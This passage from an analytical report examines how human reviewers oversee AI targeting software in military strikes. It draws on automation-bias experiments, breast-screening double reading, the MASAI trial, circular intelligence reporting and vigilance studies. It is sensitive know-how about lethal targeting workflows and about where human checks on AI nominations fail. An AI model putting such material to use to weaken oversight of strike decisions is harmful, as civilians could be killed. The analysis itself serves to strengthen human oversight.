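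Explanations can also raise acceptance without improving judgement. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect advice alike. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers. In an older experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 84 students received identical reasoning attributed either to a computer expert system or to a person, and rated the computer's advice as more objective and rational. Reviewers could show the same bias towards an AI system's well-written justification for a strike.

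Some researchers have tried giving people less information. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* discusses showing the explanation without the recommendation, on the theory that people will think about the information if they have to reach the conclusion themselves. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for shortest paths in networks and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The suggested solutions came with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews research of this kind, reports that partial solutions did better than no explanation but worse than the complete solution. Withholding evidence to make reviewers think would be hard to defend after a mistaken strike, and the results don't seem strong enough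 to justify it.

More information doesn't guarantee that people will use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Anyone testing a display on target reviewers should therefore include correct nominations that look odd and count how many of them reviewers reject.

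### Four kinds of friction

Cognitive forcing grew out of safety practice in medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis as early examples. The table gives four versions for target review, with rough estimates of the time each takes for a queue of 1,000 nominations. The 30-second delay comes from Buçinca and colleagues, and the other times are guesses.

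| Step | What the reviewer does | Extra time each | Reviewer-hours per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Records a verdict before seeing the software's | 20 seconds | 6 |
| Enforced delay | Waits before the advice appears | 30 seconds | 8 |
| Checklist | Confirms image age, protected sites and second source | 60 seconds | 17 |
| Written reason | Types one sentence to justify the approval | 30 seconds | 8 |

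The favourable results for friction began with the meal experiment. Besides the ordinary displays, Buçinca and colleagues tested three displays that made people work a little harder. One hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked for it, another asked for an answer before showing the suggestion and then allowed a change, and the third imposed the 30-second wait. After exclusions, the experiment had 199 participants.

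When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with ordinary displays followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people with one of the three forcing displays. The share who found the right ingredient despite the AI's error rose from 8 per cent with ordinary displays to 27 per cent with forcing displays. But people with no AI got 49 per cent of the same meals right, so the forcing displays recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors.

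Across all the meals, friction made no significant difference to accuracy in finding the right ingredient (57 per cent against 56). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply, as a rough estimate, that people with friction did 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that the forcing displays reduced reliance on correct advice.

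This side effect matters a great deal in targeting because correct nominations greatly outnumber false ones. If the same changes applied to the queue of 1,000, friction would keep reviewers from approving one or two of the 10 false nominations but lead them to wrongly reject about 50 more correct ones. Following up those rejections at 20 minutes each would take about 17 reviewer-hours, more than the total time added by the 30-second delay.

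The three forcing displays did not differ significantly, though few people tried each. A click takes a second or two, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait. Forced slowing also failed in visual search, which further weakens the case for a wait.

Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric judgements of the risk of violence, where three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. People also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. A commander who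 chooses an interface by asking reviewers which one they like could therefore easily pick the least effective.

Checklists have a long record in aviation, but in the engine-fire experiment pilots did worse when the automation worked through the steps for them. If targeting software ticks "no protected site within 500 metres" itself, the reviewer is relying on the software's own evidence to confirm its output. The reviewer should have to open the map and enter the distance.

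Requiring a written reason can help or harm, depending on whether it is required for approving a recommendation or for rejecting one. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that people become less willing to disagree with a system when they must justify doing so. Making rejection take more clicks than approval creates the same problem. Talbert's one-sentence rule avoids it because the rule applies to the person authorising the strike.

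Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka and colleagues in which making people accountable for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation errors, but making them accountable for a separate tracking task did not. By analogy, a reviewer who is accountable for the number of nominations cleared per shift probably won't check more carefully, regardless of what the form requires.

Of the four measures, asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's is the hardest to carry over to targeting. People in the experiments could answer without knowing the AI's answer, but a target reviewer already knows it, because the queue contains only what the software has identified as targets. Talbert's design hides only the confidence score, which is a weaker measure than the one the experimenters tested.

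To get a real first judgement from reviewers, the unit would have to mix in objects that the software did not nominate and hide which were which. Reviewing 250 such objects at five minutes each would take about 21 reviewer-hours. They would have to be plausible candidates, since nobody learns anything from rejecting obvious non-targets. A less time-consuming compromise is to ask reviewers an open question first, such as "who uses this building?", and then show them the software's answer.

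### Doctors, heart sounds and a failing system

The strongest challenge to judging first comes from Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe all 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 heart sound recordings, watched a visual trace of the sound, and classified the heart as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system.

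Before starting, participants learned that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The experimenters then made its advice less accurate over four blocks of ten recordings. The advice was right for 90 per cent of the first block, 60 per cent of the second, 50 per cent of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the experimenters also paired each sound with the trace from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

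Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before listening. The others listened first and recorded a classification and their confidence in it. They then saw the advice and could change their answer. Both groups could replay the recording as often as they liked. Schlicker and colleagues expected the people who judged first to be better at rejecting bad advice.

Averaged over both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, people who saw the advice first classified 64.6 per cent of recordings correctly, compared with 52.1 per cent for people who judged first. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but in the opposite direction to the prediction.

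The experiment showed no sign of a benefit from judging first, where one should have been easy to see, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that judging first does harm. The gap amounts to one and a quarter recordings per person in a block of ten, and results varied widely within each group. A simple test on the last block alone, using the published averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

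Participants who judged the recordings before seeing the system's advice did about as well unaided at the end of the four blocks as at the beginning. When they then saw wrong advice, they often gave up a correct answer. Their initial confidence fell as the system got worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants took the advertised 96 per cent seriously and doubted themselves when the system disagreed.

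After a block in which every piece of advice was wrong, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 37.5 per cent said its reliability had dropped.

The experiment differs from target review in several ways, so military reviewers might do better or worse than its participants. Half the recordings were abnormal, the decline took only 40 cases, and participants had no patient to examine and nobody to ask. Real malfunctions may be subtler, and real reviewers may be more tired. But military reviewers could receive training in their oversight role, and their cases give them more information than a few seconds of sound. The experiment also tested whether people notice a system breaking down, which is a different problem from catching one false nomination in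 a hundred.

Schlicker and colleagues recommend that the organisation monitor for system breakdowns, because it can see patterns across many users. The earlier queue shows why this could work. Suppose the share of false nominations rises from 1 to 10 per cent and reviewers still catch 70 per cent of them. One reviewer's rejections would rise from about 7 to 13 in an eight-hour shift, which could be mistaken for normal variation. Across the whole queue they would rise from about 76 to 133 a day, which a supervisor would see at once on a simple chart. Counting rejections takes no reviewer time, but it would fail if reviewers drifted towards the software's view, as the doctors did, so it can't replace finding out what some of the targets actually were.

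The article gives no decision times, though Schlicker and colleagues accept that judging first takes longer. They suggest that people who regularly make their own diagnosis may keep the skill of making one, a benefit that a short experiment couldn't measure.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Most forms of friction are the same for every nomination. Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, argue for two designs that adapt to each case. They are mainly concerned with what they call strong automation bias, in which people follow the machine despite knowing about evidence against it. Schlicker's participants who judged before seeing the machine's advice and then gave up a correct answer seem to be examples.

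Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong bias defeats the purpose of having a human reviewer. An officer who says "there was evidence against it, but the system is usually right" has explained why they trust the system but not why this person may be killed. The reviewer's job is to treat the nomination as something that evidence can overturn.

A reflection machine is software that asks the user questions about a recommendation. It might ask why the system flagged a house, who else could be living there, or what the reviewer would expect to see if the recommendation were wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this carries less risk of automation bias than ordinary advice because it gives the user no conclusion to accept. That seems right, but questions also steer people. For example, software that always asks about vehicles will draw attention away from passengers.

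A defeater is a warning that gives a specific reason to doubt the output. Jovchevski and colleagues take the idea from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025). An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, for example "the thermal image is 40 minutes old". A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, for example "children entered this building on three mornings this week". Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they show the user the contrary evidence.

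Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Decisions that take seconds leave no room for reflection. A compulsory conversation with software can become a formality, so they want unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to the substance of an answer. Too many defeaters would overload people, who might start ignoring them. The paper makes a philosophical and design argument and reports no trial of either tool. The results from heart sounds and psychiatry are a reason to run a trial before buying anything.

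If a defeater appeared on 80 per cent of false nominations and 10 per cent of correct ones, it would appear 107 times in the queue of 1,000, on 8 false nominations and 99 correct ones. Spending five extra minutes on each of these would take about 9 reviewer-hours, compared with 83 for the whole queue, and only the flagged nominations would be delayed. But reviewers would soon notice that about 12 of every 13 warnings were needless.

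Defeaters can't draw on footage that the software has discarded, and the reviewer may take the lack of a warning as reassurance. A separate team with its own data feeds could write the rebutting defeaters, but this would be a form of independent corroboration, with the same delays.

### Warnings and practice with failures

The simplest measure is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with an easy task. Participants decided whether made-up tissue samples were diseased by judging which of two cell colours was more common. The AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 samples, always on the same mixture of colours. Everyone then judged another 25 samples without the AI.

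In the first experiment, 175 students received one of three introductions to the AI. On samples where the AI's advice was wrong, the error rate was 13 per cent among students who had read that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, 20 per cent among those who had read that 80 per cent were correct, and 29 per cent among those who had read neither. Only the first and last groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the assisted phase, so the results are at best suggestive evidence that "20 per cent wrong" works better than "80 per cent correct". Unlike most of the measures above, the warnings did not make people noticeably worse on samples where the advice was right.

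A general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in the second experiment, from about 30 to 17 per cent on samples where the AI gave bad advice. In the third experiment, it made little difference to errors on those samples while the AI was on (32 per cent with the warning, 35 without). The error rate for people who worked without the AI was 4 per cent. The warning seemed to help after the AI was switched off, when warned people did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI.

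The students who had no information about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate afterwards (22 per cent, when it was actually 17), yet they had followed its bad advice more than anyone else. Knowing roughly how often a system fails is evidently different from recognising a particular failure.

High stakes don't necessarily prevent complacency. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people made simulated life-or-death decisions from ambiguous images with a robot adviser. The robot introduced itself as fallible and then gave random advice, but people still often reversed their choices when it disagreed. A briefing slide that calls the system fallible is unlikely to work much better than the robot's own warning.

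Warning target reviewers about errors would at least take almost no effort. "Expect about one false nomination per shift" is probably a better warning than "the system is 99 per cent accurate", although both describe the same queue at five minutes a case. Vicente and Matute's figure of 20 per cent is more alarming than 1 per cent, so the effect may well be smaller for target reviewers.

Letting people see the system fail during training ought to be more convincing, but exposure alone may not be enough. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which users who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less, and others in which a bad first impression made people less willing to take good advice. To avoid such effects, they kept wrong advice out of their own first ten samples. In the first maze experiment, the AI erred on two of the ten practice mazes in the easier conditions, without immediate feedback,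 and participants still accepted wrong suggestions in the test.

General training about AI doesn't fully protect people from complacency either. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Training for target review should probably be more specific, using past false nominations from the same system and telling reviewers the answer after each case. It would also include enough correct nominations that reviewers learn which errors to look for instead of simply rejecting more. Fifty such cases at five minutes each would take a new reviewer a little over four hours, and doing them outside the live queue would avoid delaying real nominations.

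## Team and shift studies of second reviewers, corroboration and rotation

Display changes and friction act on a single reviewer. A commander can also add another person, another model or another source of information. Any of these may be counted as a "second check", but they remove different errors.

If software labels a coalition-operated T-72 as hostile, a second officer looking at the same image would probably repeat the mistake, and so would a second model trained on the same labelled pictures. A radio call to the allied unit would confirm that the tank is friendly.

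| Added check | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Second person, same evidence | Slips, tiredness, one person's misreading | Anything the images and files hide or get wrong |
| Second model, same data | Quirks of the first model's design or training | Wrong labels, stale sensor data, discarded footage |
| Second source of evidence | False or missing information in the first source | A deception that fools both sources, and bad judgement by the reviewer |

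### Two people reading the same images

The best evidence on adding a second person comes from double reading in English breast screening. Two trained readers separately decide from each woman's mammograms whether to recall her for further tests, and a third reader or a small group settles disagreements, a step called arbitration. Just under 1 per cent of the women turn out to have cancer, close to the share of false nominations in the earlier queue. A recall corresponds to rejecting a nomination.

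*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of records on 805,206 women. First readers recalled 4.76 per cent of them. Adding the women whom only the second reader wanted to recall raised the figure to 6.19 per cent, but arbitration cut it to 4.08 per cent, so the whole procedure recalled fewer women than the first readers alone would have. It also found more cancers, since only the second reader spotted 627 of the 7,055 detected (8.9 per cent). These 627 were smaller on average and tended to be of lower grade, so finding them may have mattered less than finding the others.

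The second reader found one extra cancer for every 1,284 women. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues report an average reading time of 69 seconds per woman in the English programme. At that speed, second readers spend about 25 hours on each extra cancer, not counting any arbitration.

Without arbitration, a second reader adds false alarms as well as detections. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screenings and counts every woman whom either radiologist recalled. The second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000, or about six and a half more false alarms for each extra cancer.

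The same trade-off appeared in the earlier queue when a second reviewer could block nominations. With an error correlation of 0.5, expected misses fell from 3 to 1.95, but false rejections rose from 69 to 102. The two reviewers would disagree on about 66 nominations. If a third reviewer of equal skill, with equally correlated errors, settled those, there would be about 2.6 misses and 42 false rejections. Both figures are lower than a single reviewer's, as in England. At ten minutes per nomination, arbitration would add 11 reviewer-hours to the 167 for double review. Most of its benefit would be fewer false rejections, so an armed force more worried about misses should let one rejection stop a nomination until somebody produces new evidence.

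English figures also allow a rough estimate of how often readers make the same errors. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) report that first readers missed 9.0 per cent of the 9,656 cancers the programme found, and second readers missed 3.2 per cent. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, for every 100 cancers found at screening, about 23 others that got past both readers came to light within three years. Not all of these were visible on the images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 such cancers and judged that 18 had been missed outright or had shown significant signs.

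If that share also holds in England, both readers missed about 8 per cent of the findable cancers, compared with about 2 per cent if their errors had been independent. That implies a correlation of around 0.55 between their errors. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it mixes two kinds of imaging and rests on only 46 cases, but it suggests that 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for two skilled people looking at the same pictures. Wolfe's paired searchers also tended to miss the same targets.

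### Hiding the first reviewer's verdict

At many English breast screening centres, the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues compared these second readers with others whose software hid it. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, second readers agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they could not. Some second readers were apparently following their colleague, and a case can skip arbitration when they do.

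A second target reviewer would more often be tempted to follow an approval than a rejection. The English data are reassuring on this point, because when the first reader had not recalled a woman, the second recalled her 2.3 per cent of the time whether or not the first decision was visible. In a less reassuring Dutch study cited by Cooper and colleagues, readers working without arbitration found 83 per cent of cancers when they could not see each other's verdicts and 76 per cent when they could.

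Neither comparison randomly assigned which readers saw the first reader's verdict. In England, first readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the software hid their decisions from the second reader. First readers had no earlier verdict to see, so the centres must have differed in other ways. Still, hiding a verdict takes no reviewer time and causes no delay. Target review would also require hiding the first reviewer's notes, since a remark such as "pattern of life consistent" reveals the verdict.

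Arbitration can cause long delays if it depends on a meeting. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, describe a breast clinic in Bath that held a weekly meeting to discuss disputed and agreed recalls, which came to 395 of 2,673 mammograms. Targeting staff could not wait for a weekly meeting, but an on-call arbiter would have to be awake, security-cleared and available.

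The number of disputes depends on who the reviewers are. At a Scottish centre, Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), found that readers disagreed on 0.7 per cent of mammograms when the team was experienced and 2.5 per cent when it was less experienced. A unit that rotates in many new reviewers should therefore plan for more arbitration. Very few disputes could reflect skill or reviewers copying one another.

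### Checking less because someone else will check

When two people share a task, each may put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe how researchers in Berlin study it. Volunteers perform three tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant, one of which is to cross-check an automated process that almost never fails. Some volunteers are the only operator, while others share the responsibility.

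*Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports that people who worked together and did not expect individual feedback made fewer cross-checks than people working alone, and found 25 per cent fewer automation failures. Their combined performance as a team was no better than that of one person working alone. When team members expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the team did better than one person.

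Crews do not automatically resist automation bias better than individuals, and any advantage they have depends on each member being answerable for his or her own checks. Suppose that two target reviewers would each catch 70 per cent of false nominations when working alone, but a quarter fewer, 52.5 per cent, when working together. With the same error correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss 35 per cent of false nominations. One conscientious reviewer working alone would miss 30 per cent, in half the reviewer-hours.

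Seeded false nominations could supply the missing feedback. The testing cell would send each seed to both reviewers separately and score them individually, so that one reviewer's performance could not mask the other's. At 100 seeds a day, this would take about 17 reviewer-hours instead of 8. Audits that attribute results only to the team would not provide the same feedback.

People may slack off in the same way when the colleague is a machine. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes an experiment in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components for faults. Half worked alone, and the others double-checked components that a robot had supposedly already inspected. Pinker reports that people treated the robot much as they treat human partners. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports that the researchers saw the laboratory setting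 as the main limitation, because participants knew they were being watched. They expected a greater loss of motivation on long, routine shifts with little feedback. Target reviewers always work as double-checkers, because the software has already assessed every nomination they see, and a second human reviewer is the third to check it.

### Software as the second reader

A large Swedish trial tested whether software could take over part of the second reader's work. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the software gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University, which ran the trial, says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

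Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later, clearer figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, with 44 per cent less reading work and no significant rise in false alarms.

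The number of women who develop cancer between screenings is a better measure of dangerous misses than the number of cancers detected, because some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports this result for the whole trial of more than 105,000 women. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, but the trial established only that screening with AI was no worse. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers and standard double reading found 73.8 per cent, while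 both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

When these results appeared, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Earlier software had already come close to replacing a second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 trial by Gilbert and colleagues in which one experienced reader with computer aid found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9 per cent compared with 3.4 per cent for two readers.

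The radiologists in MASAI saw the software's marks while reading, so the trial shows that the combination works but doesn't show that the radiologists checked the software independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read without seeing the software's output. Any case above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading. It is the closer model for targeting because people are poor at checking a machine's answer once they have seen it.

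An armed force could copy the triage part of MASAI by having a second model score each nomination for signs that it is false. Sending the highest-scoring tenth to two reviewers and the rest to one would take about 92 reviewer-hours a day, compared with 167 for full double review. The model would add only seconds. If 6 of the 10 false nominations fell into that tenth, expected misses would be about 2.4, compared with 3 under single review and 1.95 under full double review.

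That saving depends on a model that can recognise false nominations, which is difficult. MASAI's software ranked every woman who came for screening, most of them plainly healthy, whereas a target queue contains only objects that one model has already rated as likely targets. The Swedish researchers could also wait to see who developed cancer and confirm it by biopsy, but few target reviews are ever checked against evidence that reliable.

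### When two models count as independent

Software can catch things that two people have missed. When researchers ran an AI model on the 46 missed or later-appearing cancers mentioned above, it marked the right spot in 16 and the wrong spot in 11. Because the set contained only cancers, the test couldn't measure how many healthy women the model would have flagged.

Two models may complement each other much less. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 93.5 per cent against 87.1. For cancers that appeared later, the versions were almost identical, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. If a targeting upgrade likewise improves performance only on cases people already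 catch, running the old version alongside the new one would be a weak check.

The same article reports that systems from different developers reached nearly equal overall accuracy in the Norwegian programme, but this doesn't show whether they make the same errors. Running both models on past false nominations would reveal how many each endorses and how many they both endorse. If each endorses 30 of 100 such cases, an overlap of about 9 would suggest independent errors, while an overlap of 20 would suggest a correlation of about 0.5, no better than the rough estimate for two people reading one mammogram.

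Before running that test, a buyer can ask where the models might share a source of error:

- the training images, or the contractor who labelled them
- a common base model that both developers adapted
- the sensor feed, including any step that discards footage
- the definition of a target, for instance whether "armed man" includes a guard at a clinic

Using models from different companies does not rule out any of these. If two models take the same fused picture as input, an armed force should count them as one source, however different their code is. Even if the models use separate feeds, it should give their agreement little extra weight until the test on past false nominations has shown that they fail on different cases.

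### Two reports from one origin

A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. In circular reporting, a single claim arrives by two routes and so appears to be confirmed. Intelligence files are prone to this because analysts summarise and pass on each other's reports, often without saying where the information originally came from.

Suppose that on Monday a drone operator sees men carrying long objects, which could be tent poles, into a school annexe and writes "possible weapons store". On Tuesday a brigade summary lists the annexe as a suspected weapons store. An allied analyst reads the summary and adds the site to a partner database. On Thursday targeting software finds the drone report and the partner's entry, counts them as two sources from two countries, and raises its confidence score. A reviewer who asks for corroboration gets it at once, even though both entries rest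 on the drone operator's single sighting.

Software makes a shorter loop possible. A model nominates the annexe, an officer mentions the nomination in a daily report, and the model later processes that report as human intelligence. If the model's confidence rises as a result, its own nomination has been treated as corroborating evidence.

A workable rule would count origins, because counting reports or agencies can't detect this problem. Each report would carry an identifier giving the sensor or person that made the original observation and the time. Two reports would corroborate each other only if their chains led back to different observations by different sensors or people, and the second chain contained no output from the nominating system. A report with no traceable origin would not count. In the school example, both chains end at Monday's drone flight, so the site has one source.

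Secrecy makes the rule hard to apply, because agencies protect the names of their informants and the abilities of their sensors. Coded identifiers could solve much of this problem by letting the software match reports that share an origin without revealing what the origin is. An informant who talks to two agencies under two code names would still appear to be two sources unless someone with access to both sets of files compared them.

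Corroborating sources need separate origins, but they can still share an error. A decoy tank, for example, can look real in both drone and satellite images. The second source also has to bear on the point in doubt. Drone footage confirming the location of the journalist whom SKYNET flagged would not have helped. Reviewers should therefore write down what they are unsure of before asking for a second source. They should then ask the analyst an open question, such as "What is this building used for?", instead of asking for confirmation that it is a weapons store. Hiding the first reader's verdict helps in double reading for the same reason.

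Corroboration could remove more misses than a second reviewer does. Suppose a separate source supports 20 per cent of false nominations and 90 per cent of sound ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. Of the 3 false nominations that a single reviewer approves each day, 0.6 would remain on average. About 92 sound nominations a day would lack support and have to wait or lapse.

The time corroboration takes depends on whether the evidence already exists. Tracing the origins of reports by hand at two minutes per nomination would take about 33 reviewer-hours a day, while software could do it in seconds if every report carried an identifier. Collecting new evidence, at 20 minutes of a drone crew's time for each of the 924 nominations that the reviewer approves, would take 308 crew-hours a day, and some nominations would wait hours for an aircraft. Few forces could do that for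 a whole queue, but they could do it for buildings and for people identified only by their habits, where a single kind of data is most likely to mislead.

### How detection changes with time on task

The case for rotating reviewers is based on the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection the longer people do a monotonous watching task. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues trace the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes.

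European airports apply a stricter limit, under which screeners normally view X-ray images of cabin baggage for at most 20 minutes and then take at least ten minutes away from them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, say that the limit did not come from research on X-ray images and probably comes from the older vigilance experiments.

Professional screeners have coped better with long sessions in tests. In a simulation described in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss airport-security research centre, one group screened bags for an hour without stopping and another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection held steady in both groups. Reported stress was low in both, but somewhat higher without breaks (1.7 against 1.4 on a five-point scale). The screeners knew it was a test, and the result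 doesn't show that anyone could maintain this performance for several such sessions a day over months.

Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at a working airport. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or to the usual 20, and analysed 22 people in the first group and 19 in the second. They measured detection with fictional threats. Average hit rates were almost the same, at 85.5 and 85.7 per cent. But when bags came quickly, the long-session group sped up and caught fewer threats as the session went on. Screeners in that group could stop when they felt tired and averaged only about 35 minutes, so the trial doesn't support compulsory hour-long sessions.

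An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94 to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and to 87 per cent after 30. At slower rates it did not fall.

A target reviewer who spends five minutes on each nomination sees only four in 20 minutes, a small fraction of that pace. One who clears a nomination every ten seconds handles six a minute, which is above the 5.4 threshold. Reviewers working that fast have more reason to rotate, but the pace is the larger problem, since ten seconds leaves no time to open the source imagery. In the four-month trial, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as session length, workload, date and time of day combined.

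### The trial that reversed the reading order

In English breast screening, two readers usually work through the same batch of about 35 women in the same order. If both become less attentive towards the end (the vigilance decrement), they will miss cancers in the same women. Having one reader start from the other end would cost almost nothing and would give each woman at least one fairly fresh reader.

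Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested the effect of reading order in a trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. A computer randomly assigned each batch of mammograms to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The detection rate was 0.88 per cent with opposite orders and 0.87 per cent with the same order. Rates of recall and of disagreement between readers also hardly differed.

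The idea failed because its premise was wrong in this setting. Readers found cancers at the same rate at the end of a batch as at the start, but the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 6.4 per cent at the first position to 4.6 per cent at the fortieth.

The later analysis by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues followed readers for up to 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. Reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds per woman and the recall rate from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent, with fewer false alarms and no significant change in the share of cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers become less ready to recall women as they work, and that English readers start out so ready to recall that this change mostly spares healthy women. In a Norwegian study they discuss, readers found slightly fewer cancers later in a session (a drop of 0.2 per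 1,000 over the first 100 cases), with a much larger drop in false alarms.

Target reviewers might fare worse. They are probably reluctant to reject from the start, since a rejection holds up an operation, and becoming more reluctant would then cause more misses. The English readers also choose their own pace and breaks, read at least 5,000 cases a year and audit their results against their colleagues'. An armed force that wants the same endurance from its reviewers would have to provide similar conditions.

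### Fresh reviewers and lost context

These readers and screeners looked for cancers and weapons themselves, so the results don't show whether fresh people are better at checking AI advice. The mammography data do suggest that a fresh reviewer would work more slowly and reject more. If a reviewer's d' stayed at 2 and only the criterion moved, so that they wrongly rejected 10 per cent of correct nominations instead of 7, misses would fall from 3 to about 2.4 a day and false rejections would rise from 69 to 99. As with seeding, an instruction to be stricter might have the same effect.

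Rotation may also reduce complacency, which builds up over weeks of correct outputs as well as within an hour. Moving reviewers for a month to a job where they see the software's errors, such as auditing past nominations, might give them a new reason to doubt it, which a ten-minute break does not. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by comparing their catch rates on seeded errors before and after the move.

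The main thing that can be lost when reviewers rotate is context. Each mammogram or screened bag can be judged on its own, so a new reviewer can take over easily. The same is nearly true of nominations on a prepared list, provided that reviewers change between cases. With a live feed, however, the incoming reviewer may see a quiet house without knowing that two children entered it an hour ago, during the previous reviewer's shift.

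Handing over a conclusion would defeat the purpose of bringing in a fresh reviewer. Hearing "It's clear, just waiting on approval" encourages the incoming reviewer to agree, much as seeing the first reader's verdict did for some second readers of mammograms. The outgoing reviewer should pass on observations with times ("two children in at 14:10, not seen leaving") and withhold the verdict until the incoming reviewer has looked. For live feeds, their shifts should also overlap, and nobody should hand over in the last minutes before a strike.

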